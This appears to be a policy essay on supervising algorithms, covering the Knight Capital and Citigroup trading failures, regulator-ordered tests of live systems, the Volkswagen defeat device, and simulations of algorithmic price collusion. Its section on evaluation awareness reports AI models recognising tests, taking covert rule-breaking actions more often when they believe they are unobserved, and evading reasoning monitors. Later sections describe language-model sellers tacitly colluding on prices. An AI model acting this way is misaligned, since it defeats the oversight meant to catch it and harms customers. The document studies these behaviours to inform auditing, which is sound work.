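Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent out small orders to fill a customer's larger one, and a counter stopped it when the larger order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anyone had switched Power Peg on after that, it would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

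In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. Its new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code on its eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

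When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already filled. Senior staff soon noticed a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those run Power Peg too.

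Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

An automatic capital limit, which the Market Access Rule already required, would have stopped most of this. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would also have exposed the duplicates.

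Testing the new code before launch would probably not have helped, because the code worked on every server that had it. Installing it in stages didn't help either, because the programme for small investors began only on 1 August. According to the SEC, retesting Power Peg in 2005, when Knight moved the counter, could have revealed the fault.

Knight had also assessed its own compliance and concluded that it satisfied the rule. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not carry out a wider review.

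Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what the accident had already cost the firm.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, European firms had to follow much more detailed rules. On a British bank holiday in May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next.

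At 8:54 the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The only field the trader checked had lost its price feed and was using −1 as the price, so it displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

At 8:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most reported soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click and then confirmed a second box, which showed the remaining total as about $196 billion.

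The algorithm began selling at 8:56:40. Within six seconds, a monitoring screen displayed 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched the screen was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate the alerts. As prices fell, that desk phoned colleagues and consulted newswires to find out what was happening. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. A second monitoring team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, received no answer, and followed up four hours later.

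| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

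Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes. FStech's *Citigroup fined by German regulator for 2022 ‘fat fingers’ trading error* reports that the error triggered a sell-off that particularly affected Stockholm's main index. The British regulators write more cautiously that the sales "coincided" with the fall.

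A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had only a soft block at $100 million, and its warning didn't show the total because of the missing price data. London's main hard block applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion, so a basket of 349 stocks could have reached almost $700 billion without triggering it. RTS 6 doesn't mention baskets, but the FCA found that Citigroup had broken British rules requiring systems that prevent erroneous orders.

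Citigroup's algorithm, by contrast, worked as the firm expected, taking an instruction to sell and spreading the sales over the day. Tests of the algorithm alone would not have revealed the danger, which lay in the path from the trader's keyboard to the exchange. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, criticises Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them.

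The case is also evidence that limits work. Citigroup's controls were incomplete, but they still blocked or suspended more than nine-tenths of the basket by value. The algorithm's slow pace also helped, because it gave the trader time to cancel.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). BaFin also fined the bank's German unit almost €13 million for lacking effective limits and controls (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

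### What supervisors found when they checked

In November 2020, eighteen months before the accident, the PRA told Citigroup that it had too few preventive controls, including pre-trade checks. Citigroup's own auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored how traders overrode soft blocks. In March 2021, in a self-assessment requested by the PRA, Citigroup admitted weaknesses on all 11 issues the regulator had raised and listed 59 corrective actions. The PRA and the auditors had found the right problem, but Citigroup did not fix it before the accident.

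After the crash, ESMA (2024) and national regulators sent questionnaires about pre-trade controls to a sample of EU investment firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading and risk management, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Officials read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms. According to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*, governance had improved since a similar review in 2018, but the FCA still found material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing procedures and surveillance for market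 abuse. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) notes that some firms' self-assessments did not cover every part of RTS 6.

Such reviews can show that a firm lacks a control or has not documented it. They are weaker evidence that the controls would work in an emergency, because they rely largely on firms' own written descriptions. Knight's description of its controls was incomplete and partly wrong.

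In its non-binding 2026 briefing, ESMA addresses several of these weaknesses. It expects firms to count how often each control is triggered and to use the figures when they revise their limits. A limit that never blocks anything may be too loose, and a warning that traders override every day is probably useless. ESMA also recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a soft block, such as entering the order again. When software splits a large order into small ones, firms should check the running total as well as each part, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. Requiring an active step might have made Citigroup's trader look again, and checking the running total could have stopped Power Peg.

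### When a changed algorithm needs a new test

Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, but RTS 6 does not define "material change". ESMA's briefing describes it as any modification that may alter an algorithm's "behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture". Its examples include new rules for choosing a price, use in another market, a different risk threshold, a new data supplier and the retraining of a machine-learning component. So a change can be material even if nobody has edited the algorithm's code.

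Citigroup's history shows why the definition has to be that wide. One of its controls suspended sales of a stock once the price had moved by 5 per cent. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed it again until after the accident. At 5 per cent, the control would have suspended more of the erroneous orders. In another part of the business, traders changed a limit about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a check it considered redundant. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control against duplicate orders, and four months later the system sent more than a million orders for a single share.

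ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose an algorithm normally sends orders for 1,000 shares, and its firm retests it only if a single update changes the order size by more than 10 per cent. Each week the algorithm recalibrates itself and raises the size by 2 per cent. No update triggers a test, but after 26 weeks the usual order is 1,000 × 1.02²⁶, or about 1,673 shares. If the firm compared each version with the last one it had tested, the fifth update would trigger a test, because the total increase would then exceed 10 per cent.

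This solution works because order size is a single number. A learning algorithm may change in many small ways at once, so the firm has to choose which changes to measure.

### Tests, limits and stops for AI agents

AI developers already do some of this. They test their models before release, and the EU's AI Act requires it for the most capable general-purpose models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, which resembles the cautious launch in RTS 6.

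OpenAI also describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At the average rate of its failure, Knight would have made about 52,000 trades in 35 seconds. But Knight's main problem was the 45 minutes its staff took to stop the orders. A fast switch is of little use unless someone knows when to press it and has the authority to press it. A company that runs an agent on another developer's model also needs its own switch, such as a way to revoke the agent's access to e-mail and payments.

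In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of stopping a whole market. Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but agents that respond similarly to the same events could make a crisis worse. The Bank is experimenting with simulations of such agents, and Breeden suggested these could be used to explore whether markets need a counterpart to circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models.

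Officials can halt trading on an exchange before they know whose software is at fault, because every order passes through the exchange's systems. Agents that book travel or answer customers have no such common gateway. The nearest equivalent is a large model developer, but cutting off a model would also stop every agent that was using it properly. Some would stop halfway through a task, such as after paying for a flight but before booking the hotel. RTS 6 requires trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder, and a similar duty for agents would mean planning for unfinished tasks.

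The argument for applying the whole method to agents has four steps, each open to an objection.

1. A company can test its agent well enough for a regulator to learn something from the results. The objection is that an agent may recognise a test, and Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in testing. This matters less for tests of permissions and payment limits, since ordinary software enforces them.

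2. The company can repeat the tests whenever the agent changes. But it may edit its prompts every week, while the developer updates the underlying model. By ESMA's definition many of these changes would be material, and the length of an edit is a poor guide, since one new sentence in a prompt can affect everything the agent does. Companies can automate much of the retesting and keep using the old version of a model until the new one has passed. They would also have to compare each version with the last one they tested thoroughly, to catch gradual drift. Even so, automated tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of.

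3. The company wants the controls to work. Knight and Citigroup lost their own money, which gave them a strong reason to prevent errors, and they still neglected their controls. The incentive is weaker for a company whose agent misleads customers, because the customers bear the loss and the company may even profit. A regulator should therefore trust self-assessments of agents less than it trusts those of trading firms, and check more of them against records or tests of its own.

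4. Software outside the model can limit the damage. An order has a price and a size, and many of an agent's actions have neither. Some do have something to count, such as the money spent, messages sent or files deleted. The plumber-booking agent with a limit of €150 per payment could still pay €170 in two instalments of €85, so the limit has to apply to the whole task, as ESMA expects for orders that software has split. For actions that a company cannot count in any useful way, it can withhold permission altogether or require a person's approval. Approval has its own weakness, as the 711 warnings at Citigroup demonstrated, and Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person involved in every action an agent takes.

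A regulator could require spending limits, restricted permissions and a working kill switch without waiting for better tests of the models. These controls would do little to stop an agent from sending a customer a false statement or sending a confidential file to the wrong person, since a single permitted message is enough to cause the harm. To assess that risk, someone has to observe what the agent writes and does when it deals with people.

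## Ordering a test of a live system

An authority that doubts a firm's own tests can choose the tests itself. In an ordered test, the firm must run its live system on inputs the authority picks, or change how the system treats some users, and report the results. Suppose officials suspect that a hotel booking site charges more to people who search on an expensive phone. They could order the site to price the same rooms twice, once for an expensive phone and once for a cheap one. Or they could order it to ignore phone type for a random tenth of its visitors for a month and report what those visitors paid.

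Officials can also test a system from outside, using accounts or programs that imitate customers. They can do this without the firm's knowledge, but they can vary only what a customer can vary. With an order, they can change an input that customers never see, such as the commission a hotel pays to the site. A regulatory sandbox differs from both because the firm volunteers for it and usually gets something in return.

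### Legal powers to order a test

The UK has the clearest power to order a test of a live system. Since January 2025, section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has let the CMA require a firm to generate information that doesn't yet exist. The CMA can tell the firm to "vary their usual conduct" towards some or all users, or to "perform a specified demonstration or test". The power is limited to the CMA's digital markets work, which mainly concerns a few very large technology firms.

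Normally, the firm runs the test and reports the result. CMA officials have a right to watch only after the firm has failed to comply with a notice or failed to help an expert appointed to report on it. They can then supervise the test on the premises or remotely, with the firm's engineers present, according to the CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance*. That right covers services provided from abroad, such as one run from California, but not the people or equipment there. The main protection against a dishonest report is the threat of a penalty, which the CMA can also impose on a senior manager the firm was required to name.

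In January 2026, the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* proposed extending these powers to ordinary competition and consumer cases. The government argued that investigators may need several rounds of written questions to learn how an algorithm works, and that the answers sometimes don't reveal the algorithm's role at all. The Royal Statistical Society (2026) agreed, noting that firms have an incentive not to create the evidence. A firm whose recommendations disadvantage its competitors may never have simulated how it treats different users, in which case the authority has no document to request. The CMA also supported the change, and asked that the powers cover more than algorithms, as they already do in digital markets.

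Amazon had earlier described the digital markets version as "unprecedented". Bristows warned that such orders could be onerous and found no clear limits in the CMA's draft guidance. The CMA had said, however, that it would consider whether a test was valuable, feasible and proportionate. The case for limits is stronger for orders that make a firm vary its conduct than for simulations that no customer sees, because varying conduct may give real customers a worse service while the experiment lasts.

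The extension may not go ahead. The UK government's May 2026 summary of its Competition Reform Bill did not mention algorithms, though the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright warned against concluding that ministers had dropped the idea. In late October the government was still analysing responses to its consultation. The gap already affects AI agents. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) announced that consumer protection law applied to it. But according to the consultation, the CMA could not order a test of whether an agent misleads its users, because that would be consumer protection work.

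The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission demand access to a large platform's data and algorithms, along with "information about testing" and explanations. It does not expressly let the Commission order a new test, although officials could argue that access to an algorithm includes the right to run it. Australia's "algorithm scrutiny power" is only a proposal.

### A test that changes one input

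In the hotel example, the authority picks 400 combinations of room and date. For each one, it orders the site to have its live system quote a price to a customer with an ordinary phone and to a customer with an expensive phone. The two requests are otherwise identical, and the site sends them in random order in case the system reacts to having just received a similar request.

Suppose the price shown on the expensive phone is €3 higher on average, and the differences across rooms have a standard deviation of €20. The standard error of the average is then 20 ÷ √400 = €1, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 3 ± 1.96, or roughly €1 to €5. A gap this large would be unlikely if the phone made no difference. Since nothing else changed within each pair, the authority can conclude that the phone caused the gap.

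The authority needs more pairs to detect a smaller effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true average difference of €3, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 3², or about 349 pairs. To detect a difference of €1, it needs 3,136. It should also order some pairs in which both requests are identical. If those prices differ widely too, much of the variation has nothing to do with the phone and may come, for example, from rooms selling out between requests.

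The conclusion holds for the kinds of rooms and dates in the sample, and for the version of the software that ran that week. It doesn't explain why the software charges more or settle whether doing so is unlawful. A test of one site also can't reveal collusion between several.

### What outside tests and one negotiated experiment found

There is little public record of any authority ordering a test under these powers. Most evidence on the method comes from researchers who tested systems from outside.

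Hannak and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, compared the results that 300 real users received on 16 shopping and travel sites with those of simulated users who made the same searches at the same time. They also ran identical simulated searches side by side to measure how much results varied by chance. They found some form of personalisation on nine sites. Expedia and Hotels.com, for instance, steered some users towards more expensive hotels, apparently as part of the sites' own experiments.

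Fabris and colleagues came closer to the one-input design in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021). They requested quotes through a comparison website for invented drivers who differed in a single detail. Birthplace and gender both affected the price directly, despite rules against using them. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos was quoted €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. The researchers repeated part of the test on an insurer's own website and again found that both details affected the price.

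The Italian test worked because drivers type their birthplace into a form. If the insurers had bought the same information from a data broker, an outsider could not have changed it and would have needed the insurers' cooperation to run the test.

The CMA obtained that kind of cooperation from Google through negotiation. Google planned to remove third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites, from its Chrome browser. In 2022 it gave the CMA legally binding commitments about the plan, which included testing the replacement tools with the CMA involved. In January 2024 Google switched off the cookies for 1 per cent of Chrome users, only some of whom had the new tools, while a comparison group kept its cookies. Google reported that publishers using its Ad Manager service earned 34 per cent less from automated advertising when users had neither cookies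 nor the new tools, and 20 per cent less when users had the tools but no cookies.

Those figures depended on how advertisers would bid, so nobody could have obtained them from Chrome's source code. Google had an interest in the result, but other advertising companies could identify the same groups of users and publish their own estimates. An authority could write that safeguard into an order. Google later dropped its plan to remove the cookies, and the CMA released it from the commitments in October 2025.

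### The proposal for an antitrust sandbox

Firms might be more willing to expose their software if they had something to gain. In *Pricing Algorithms and Antitrust Enforcement*, Van Cleynenbreugel (2024) proposes an "antitrust sandbox", a regulatory sandbox run by a competition authority. A firm would apply and hand over technical and economic information. It would then use its pricing algorithm on real customers for a limited time while a case team monitored the effects. Afterwards, the firm would keep, modify or abandon the algorithm. In return for taking part, it might receive immunity from fines or some protection from private lawsuits for the period of the trial.

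Van Cleynenbreugel, a law professor and part-time member of the Belgian Competition Authority, notes that firms must judge for themselves whether their conduct is lawful, but neither they nor the authorities can predict the effects of learning algorithms well. Banning the software denies customers the benefits of more efficient pricing, and even talk of a ban may deter firms from using it. But if authorities ignore the software, it may learn to collude. A supervised trial would let firms and authorities learn from a real market before anyone faced a penalty.

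He also warns that a trial would reveal nothing of interest if the algorithm lacked enough data to learn from. A sandbox open only to newcomers would miss firms whose software may already be colluding, so he would admit any firm that has taken steps to comply with the law and whose algorithm no authority has yet assessed. The authority must decide in advance how to measure harm and how long the trial will last, and it must pay for a team of technical experts, economists and lawyers. Firms also need to know what liability they will face when the trial ends, or they won't be open with the authority.

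Choosing the length of the trial may be the hardest of these problems. At the German petrol stations, where margins took about a year to start rising, a six-month trial would have found nothing wrong. In a two-year trial, drivers might have paid inflated prices for a year while the stations were immune from fines.

Relying on volunteers is also a problem. Margins at competing German stations rose only when both had adopted the software, so an authority might learn little about collusion from a single volunteer. A firm that suspects its software is colluding also has a reason not to volunteer, unless the immunity is generous. The proposal is therefore better suited to firms that want advice than to authorities that suspect an offence.

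### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

In a sandbox or an ordered test, the firm knows the authority is watching. The best-known case of a product that behaved well only when it was being tested comes from the car industry.

American regulators measured a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised this test. The software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015. When these matched the test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

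Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In their 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed on the rollers. A third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which showed that the equipment and the driving conditions had not caused the high readings.

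Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that its staff had also used a software update to make the cars better at recognising tests.

A pricing algorithm could cheat in a similar way. A firm could program it to charge competitive prices whenever requests came from an authority's network, or run a less aggressive version for the official test. Investigators who suspected this could look for the rule in the source code, as they eventually did with Volkswagen.

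### Evaluation awareness in AI models

An AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

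There is evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research tested models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. They edited the models' written reasoning and found that covert actions became rarer when the reasoning included a statement that the situation was a test, and more common when they removed such statements. Anthropic reported a related result in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document about the model's safety. When its researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations.

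The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors, programs that check a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model that recognises a test will say so.

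These experiments do not show that models set out to deceive regulators as Volkswagen's engineers did. A model may have learned in training that certain kinds of question call for careful behaviour. But the auditor faces the same difficulty in both cases, and a model has no line of code to find and no engineer who intended the result.

### Defences, and where they fail

After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it might add tests under other driving conditions, and the EU introduced road tests for new models in 2017. Software auditors have three similar defences.

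Regulators can make it harder for a firm to prepare a special version by testing without warning, for example with simulated customers. An ordered test under British law usually can't be a surprise, because it begins with a notice, and the CMA may warn the firm in advance or discuss a draft with it. The one exception is that officials investigating a suspected breach can obtain a warrant to enter premises without notice and operate the equipment they find there to produce information.

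Withholding notice of a test is less useful against evaluation awareness, because the model doesn't see the notice anyway. It recognises a test from the material it is given, such as an implausibly tidy inbox or a company that doesn't exist. An auditor who wants to know how an agent books plumbers would do better to have people with leaking taps use it, and pay for the repairs.

Another defence is to test on live traffic, as Google did with Chrome. The authority orders a change for a random share of real users and compares the outcomes. The requests are real, so they contain nothing artificial for the model to detect. But the authority can't use this method to create dangerous situations, such as giving an agent a chance to empty a real customer's bank account to see whether it does.

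Rare failures are also hard to catch. If an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and finds no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. To lower the upper limit to 1 in a million, the auditor would have to check about 3 million tasks and find no failures.

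Auditors can also compare test results with field data, as the West Virginia researchers did. Suppose an agent invents a rival quote in 2 of 1,000 test negotiations and in 12 of 1,000 real ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The agent might behave better when it recognises a test, or real plumbers might bargain harder than simulated ones. Researchers testing cars could measure the same gas with the same equipment in both settings, but auditors can count an invented quote in a real conversation only if someone notices it and the firm has kept a record of it.

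### Whether ordered tests would work for AI agents

The case for giving regulators this power over agents depends on the following premises.

1. An auditor can change one detail and attribute the difference to it. Agents make this harder, because the same instruction can lead to different actions on different runs and the websites an agent visits change from hour to hour. Random assignment and repetition deal with the variation, at the price of larger samples. The auditor could also replay saved copies of the websites, but a model might notice that they are out of date.

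2. The test produces something the auditor can measure. This is true if the question is whether a shopping agent chooses a sponsor's product more often when a sponsorship label is present. It is less true if the question is whether the agent's advice was honest, since people or another model must then grade each answer, and graders make mistakes.

3. The agent's behaviour in the test is a guide to its behaviour in use. Evaluation awareness makes this the weakest premise, and it weakens a clean result more than a bad one. If an agent deceives a customer in a test, the developer has something to explain, although it may reply that the agent knew the customer wasn't real. If the agent behaves perfectly, the auditor has learned much less. Tests on live traffic support the premise better, but only for common and fairly harmless behaviour.

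4. The regulator can give the order to a company able to carry it out. As with access to weights, that may have to be the model's developer, since a business that only uses the model usually can't suppress its internal activity as Anthropic's researchers did. The British power is not limited to one kind of firm, so it could in principle reach both companies, but only for digital markets work.

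## Simulating a market of interacting algorithms

A test ordered by a regulator examines one firm's system, but collusion takes at least two. In the example of the two shops, the Q-learning programs had settled on €8. Either program would charge €7 if its rival always charged €7, so an auditor who tested it against a fixed price of €7 would see nothing wrong. The high price appears only when the programs run together, starting from the point they had reached in the real market.

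Market crashes can arise in the same way. Suppose ten funds use software that sells a stock once its price has fallen by 3 per cent, and each sale pushes the price down by another percentage point. After a fall of 3 per cent, all ten sell, and the total fall is 13 per cent. If the funds had chosen different thresholds, of 3, 6, 9 per cent and so on, the first sale would have brought the total fall to 4 per cent and no other fund would have sold.

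To study effects like these, economists run several algorithms together in an artificial market.

### The parts of a simulated market

Economists call the participants in such a market agents, even if they are only a few lines of code. Each agent has a reward, usually its profit. Market rules turn the agents' decisions into sales or trades, and the market runs for many rounds so that agents can respond to one another. The researcher also needs a benchmark, because a price of $7 is hard to interpret without knowing what competing firms would charge.

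*Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) uses a market simple enough to solve by hand. Two firms sell similar products that cost $2 each to make. In every round, each firm sells 1,400 units, minus 200 for each dollar of its own price, plus 100 for each dollar of its rival's.

The competitive benchmark is the price at which neither firm could earn more in that round by changing only its own price. Here it is $6. Each firm sells 1,400 − 1,200 + 600 = 800 units and earns 800 × (6 − 2) = $3,200. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge $8 and earn $3,600 from each.

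When both firms charge $8, each is tempted to undercut the other. By charging $6.50 for one round, a firm would sell 900 units and earn $4,050 instead of $3,600, while its rival's profit would fall to $2,700. If both firms then charge $6 for one round before returning to $8, the cheater earns $4,050 + $3,200 = $7,250 over the two rounds, slightly more than the $7,200 it would have earned at $8. If the price stays at $6 for two rounds, the cheater earns $10,450 over three rounds instead of $10,800, so it loses money by undercutting. Whether high prices last therefore depends on the rival's response, which a test against a fixed price leaves out.

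### Learning algorithms that punished price cuts

The best-known pricing simulation is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They put two Q-learning programs in a market with 15 possible prices, from below the competitive level to above the monopoly level. Each program remembered only the previous round's prices. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and ended each session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

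To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues calculated how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the market with the $6 benchmark, firms that earned $3,500 each would have a profit gain of 300 ÷ 400, or 75 per cent. The Q-learning programs averaged profit gains between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. They could communicate only through their prices.

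High profits alone don't prove collusion, since a program may have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round and let the other follow the strategy it had learned. The other program cut its price too, to about 1.54 when the starting price was 1.78. In most cases, both prices returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program forced to cut its price earned less than if it had kept its price unchanged.

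Two further checks support this reading. When the researchers made the programs give little weight to future profits, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of the remaining gain. Programs that had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a price cut, also priced close to the competitive level.

But the same program did not always reach the same result. In one representative set of 1,000 sessions, both programs settled on the same fixed price in only 28 per cent. In the rest, they charged different prices or moved through a repeating cycle of prices. A regulator who knew everything about the software could have predicted that prices would probably be high, but not what any particular pair of sellers would charge.

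### Language models as sellers

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested large language models, the AI models behind chatbots and most AI agents, in the same kind of market. Unlike Q-learning programs, which begin with no knowledge of markets, these models were trained on a great deal of text about markets. Each seller was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 instructed to maximise long-run profit. In every round, it received up to 100 past rounds of prices and its own sales, along with the notes it had written in the previous round, and then set a price. Nothing in the instructions suggested collusion, and the sellers were not told that their rival was a computer.

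The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. One repeated that the seller should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. They ran each version 21 times, for 300 rounds each time. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. The sellers given the first version answered correctly when the researchers asked them about the effect of a price cut, so ignorance of that effect does not explain their higher prices.

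To find out why the sellers kept their prices up, Fish and colleagues also went back to early rounds of finished runs and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by about 5 per cent of the monopolist's mark-up over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. Changing the notes gives better evidence than only reading them, because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its actions.

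The evidence of punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning study, where the programs responded far more strongly to each other's prices. If the rival's price had been 10 cents lower in the previous round, a seller with the first version of the instructions charged on average about 1 cent less. With the second version, the response was about a fifth of a cent and barely distinguishable from chance.

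Prices also stayed high in versions of the experiment where demand varied randomly, where the two sellers had different instructions, and where the researchers told sellers to prefer early profits to late ones. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first version's test with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The profit gain, by the measure above, was about 43 per cent.

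This creates a problem for a shopkeeper who acts in good faith. Daniel Glad, a US Department of Justice official whom Fish and colleagues quote, has warned firms that "'The model did it' is not compliance." When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no. An auditor would have learned nothing from this about how the model sets prices. The auditor would also have found no forbidden sentence in the instructions, since both versions look harmless.

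Neves and Bussmann, of Brazil's competition authority, CADE, wanted to find out whether an authority could use such simulations itself. They tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in English and Portuguese and a Brazilian model, Sabiá-3, in Portuguese. Some sellers had neutral instructions. Others had an extra sentence encouraging them to explore prices actively in search of more profit, and some of those could also talk to their rival before setting a price. The table gives the results for the two firms in each run. For comparison, the competitive price is $6 and the competitive profit is $3,200.

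| Model and language | Instructions | Median prices | Average profits per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | Neutral | $6.80 and $6.20 | $3,171 and $3,184 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | Neutral | $7.10 and $7.00 | $3,546 and $3,443 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | Neutral | $7.49 and $7.36 | $3,430 and $3,421 |
| Gemini, English | Explore | $7.30 and $7.30 | $3,331 and $3,411 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | Explore | $8.30 and $8.30 | $3,555 and $3,560 |
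| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | Explore | $7.01 and $8.90 | $4,413 and $2,208 |
| Gemini, English | Explore and talk | $6.79 and $6.82 | $3,076 and $3,094 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | Explore and talk | $4.95 and $5.44 | $2,704 and $2,753 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | Explore and talk | $7.02 and $7.21 | $3,105 and $3,093 |

Neves and Bussmann conclude that the models colluded tacitly, and that both the language and the extra sentence affected the result. Their figures support a more cautious conclusion. Median prices were above $6 in every run without conversation, but the neutral English-language sellers earned slightly less than competing firms would have because their prices fluctuated so much. One Sabiá-3 seller seems to have made a mistake rather than colluded, since it charged more than a monopolist would and lost customers to its rival.

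Conversation did not help the sellers either. In all three runs where they could talk, both earned less than the competitive profit. Neves and Bussmann write that Gemini did better in Portuguese than in English when the sellers could talk, but their figures show lower prices and profits in Portuguese. They also report representative runs rather than averages over many runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

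A basic simulation of 400 rounds cost about $1.51 with Sabiá-3 and $0.18 with Gemini, so even an authority with a very small data unit could afford to repeat it hundreds of times.

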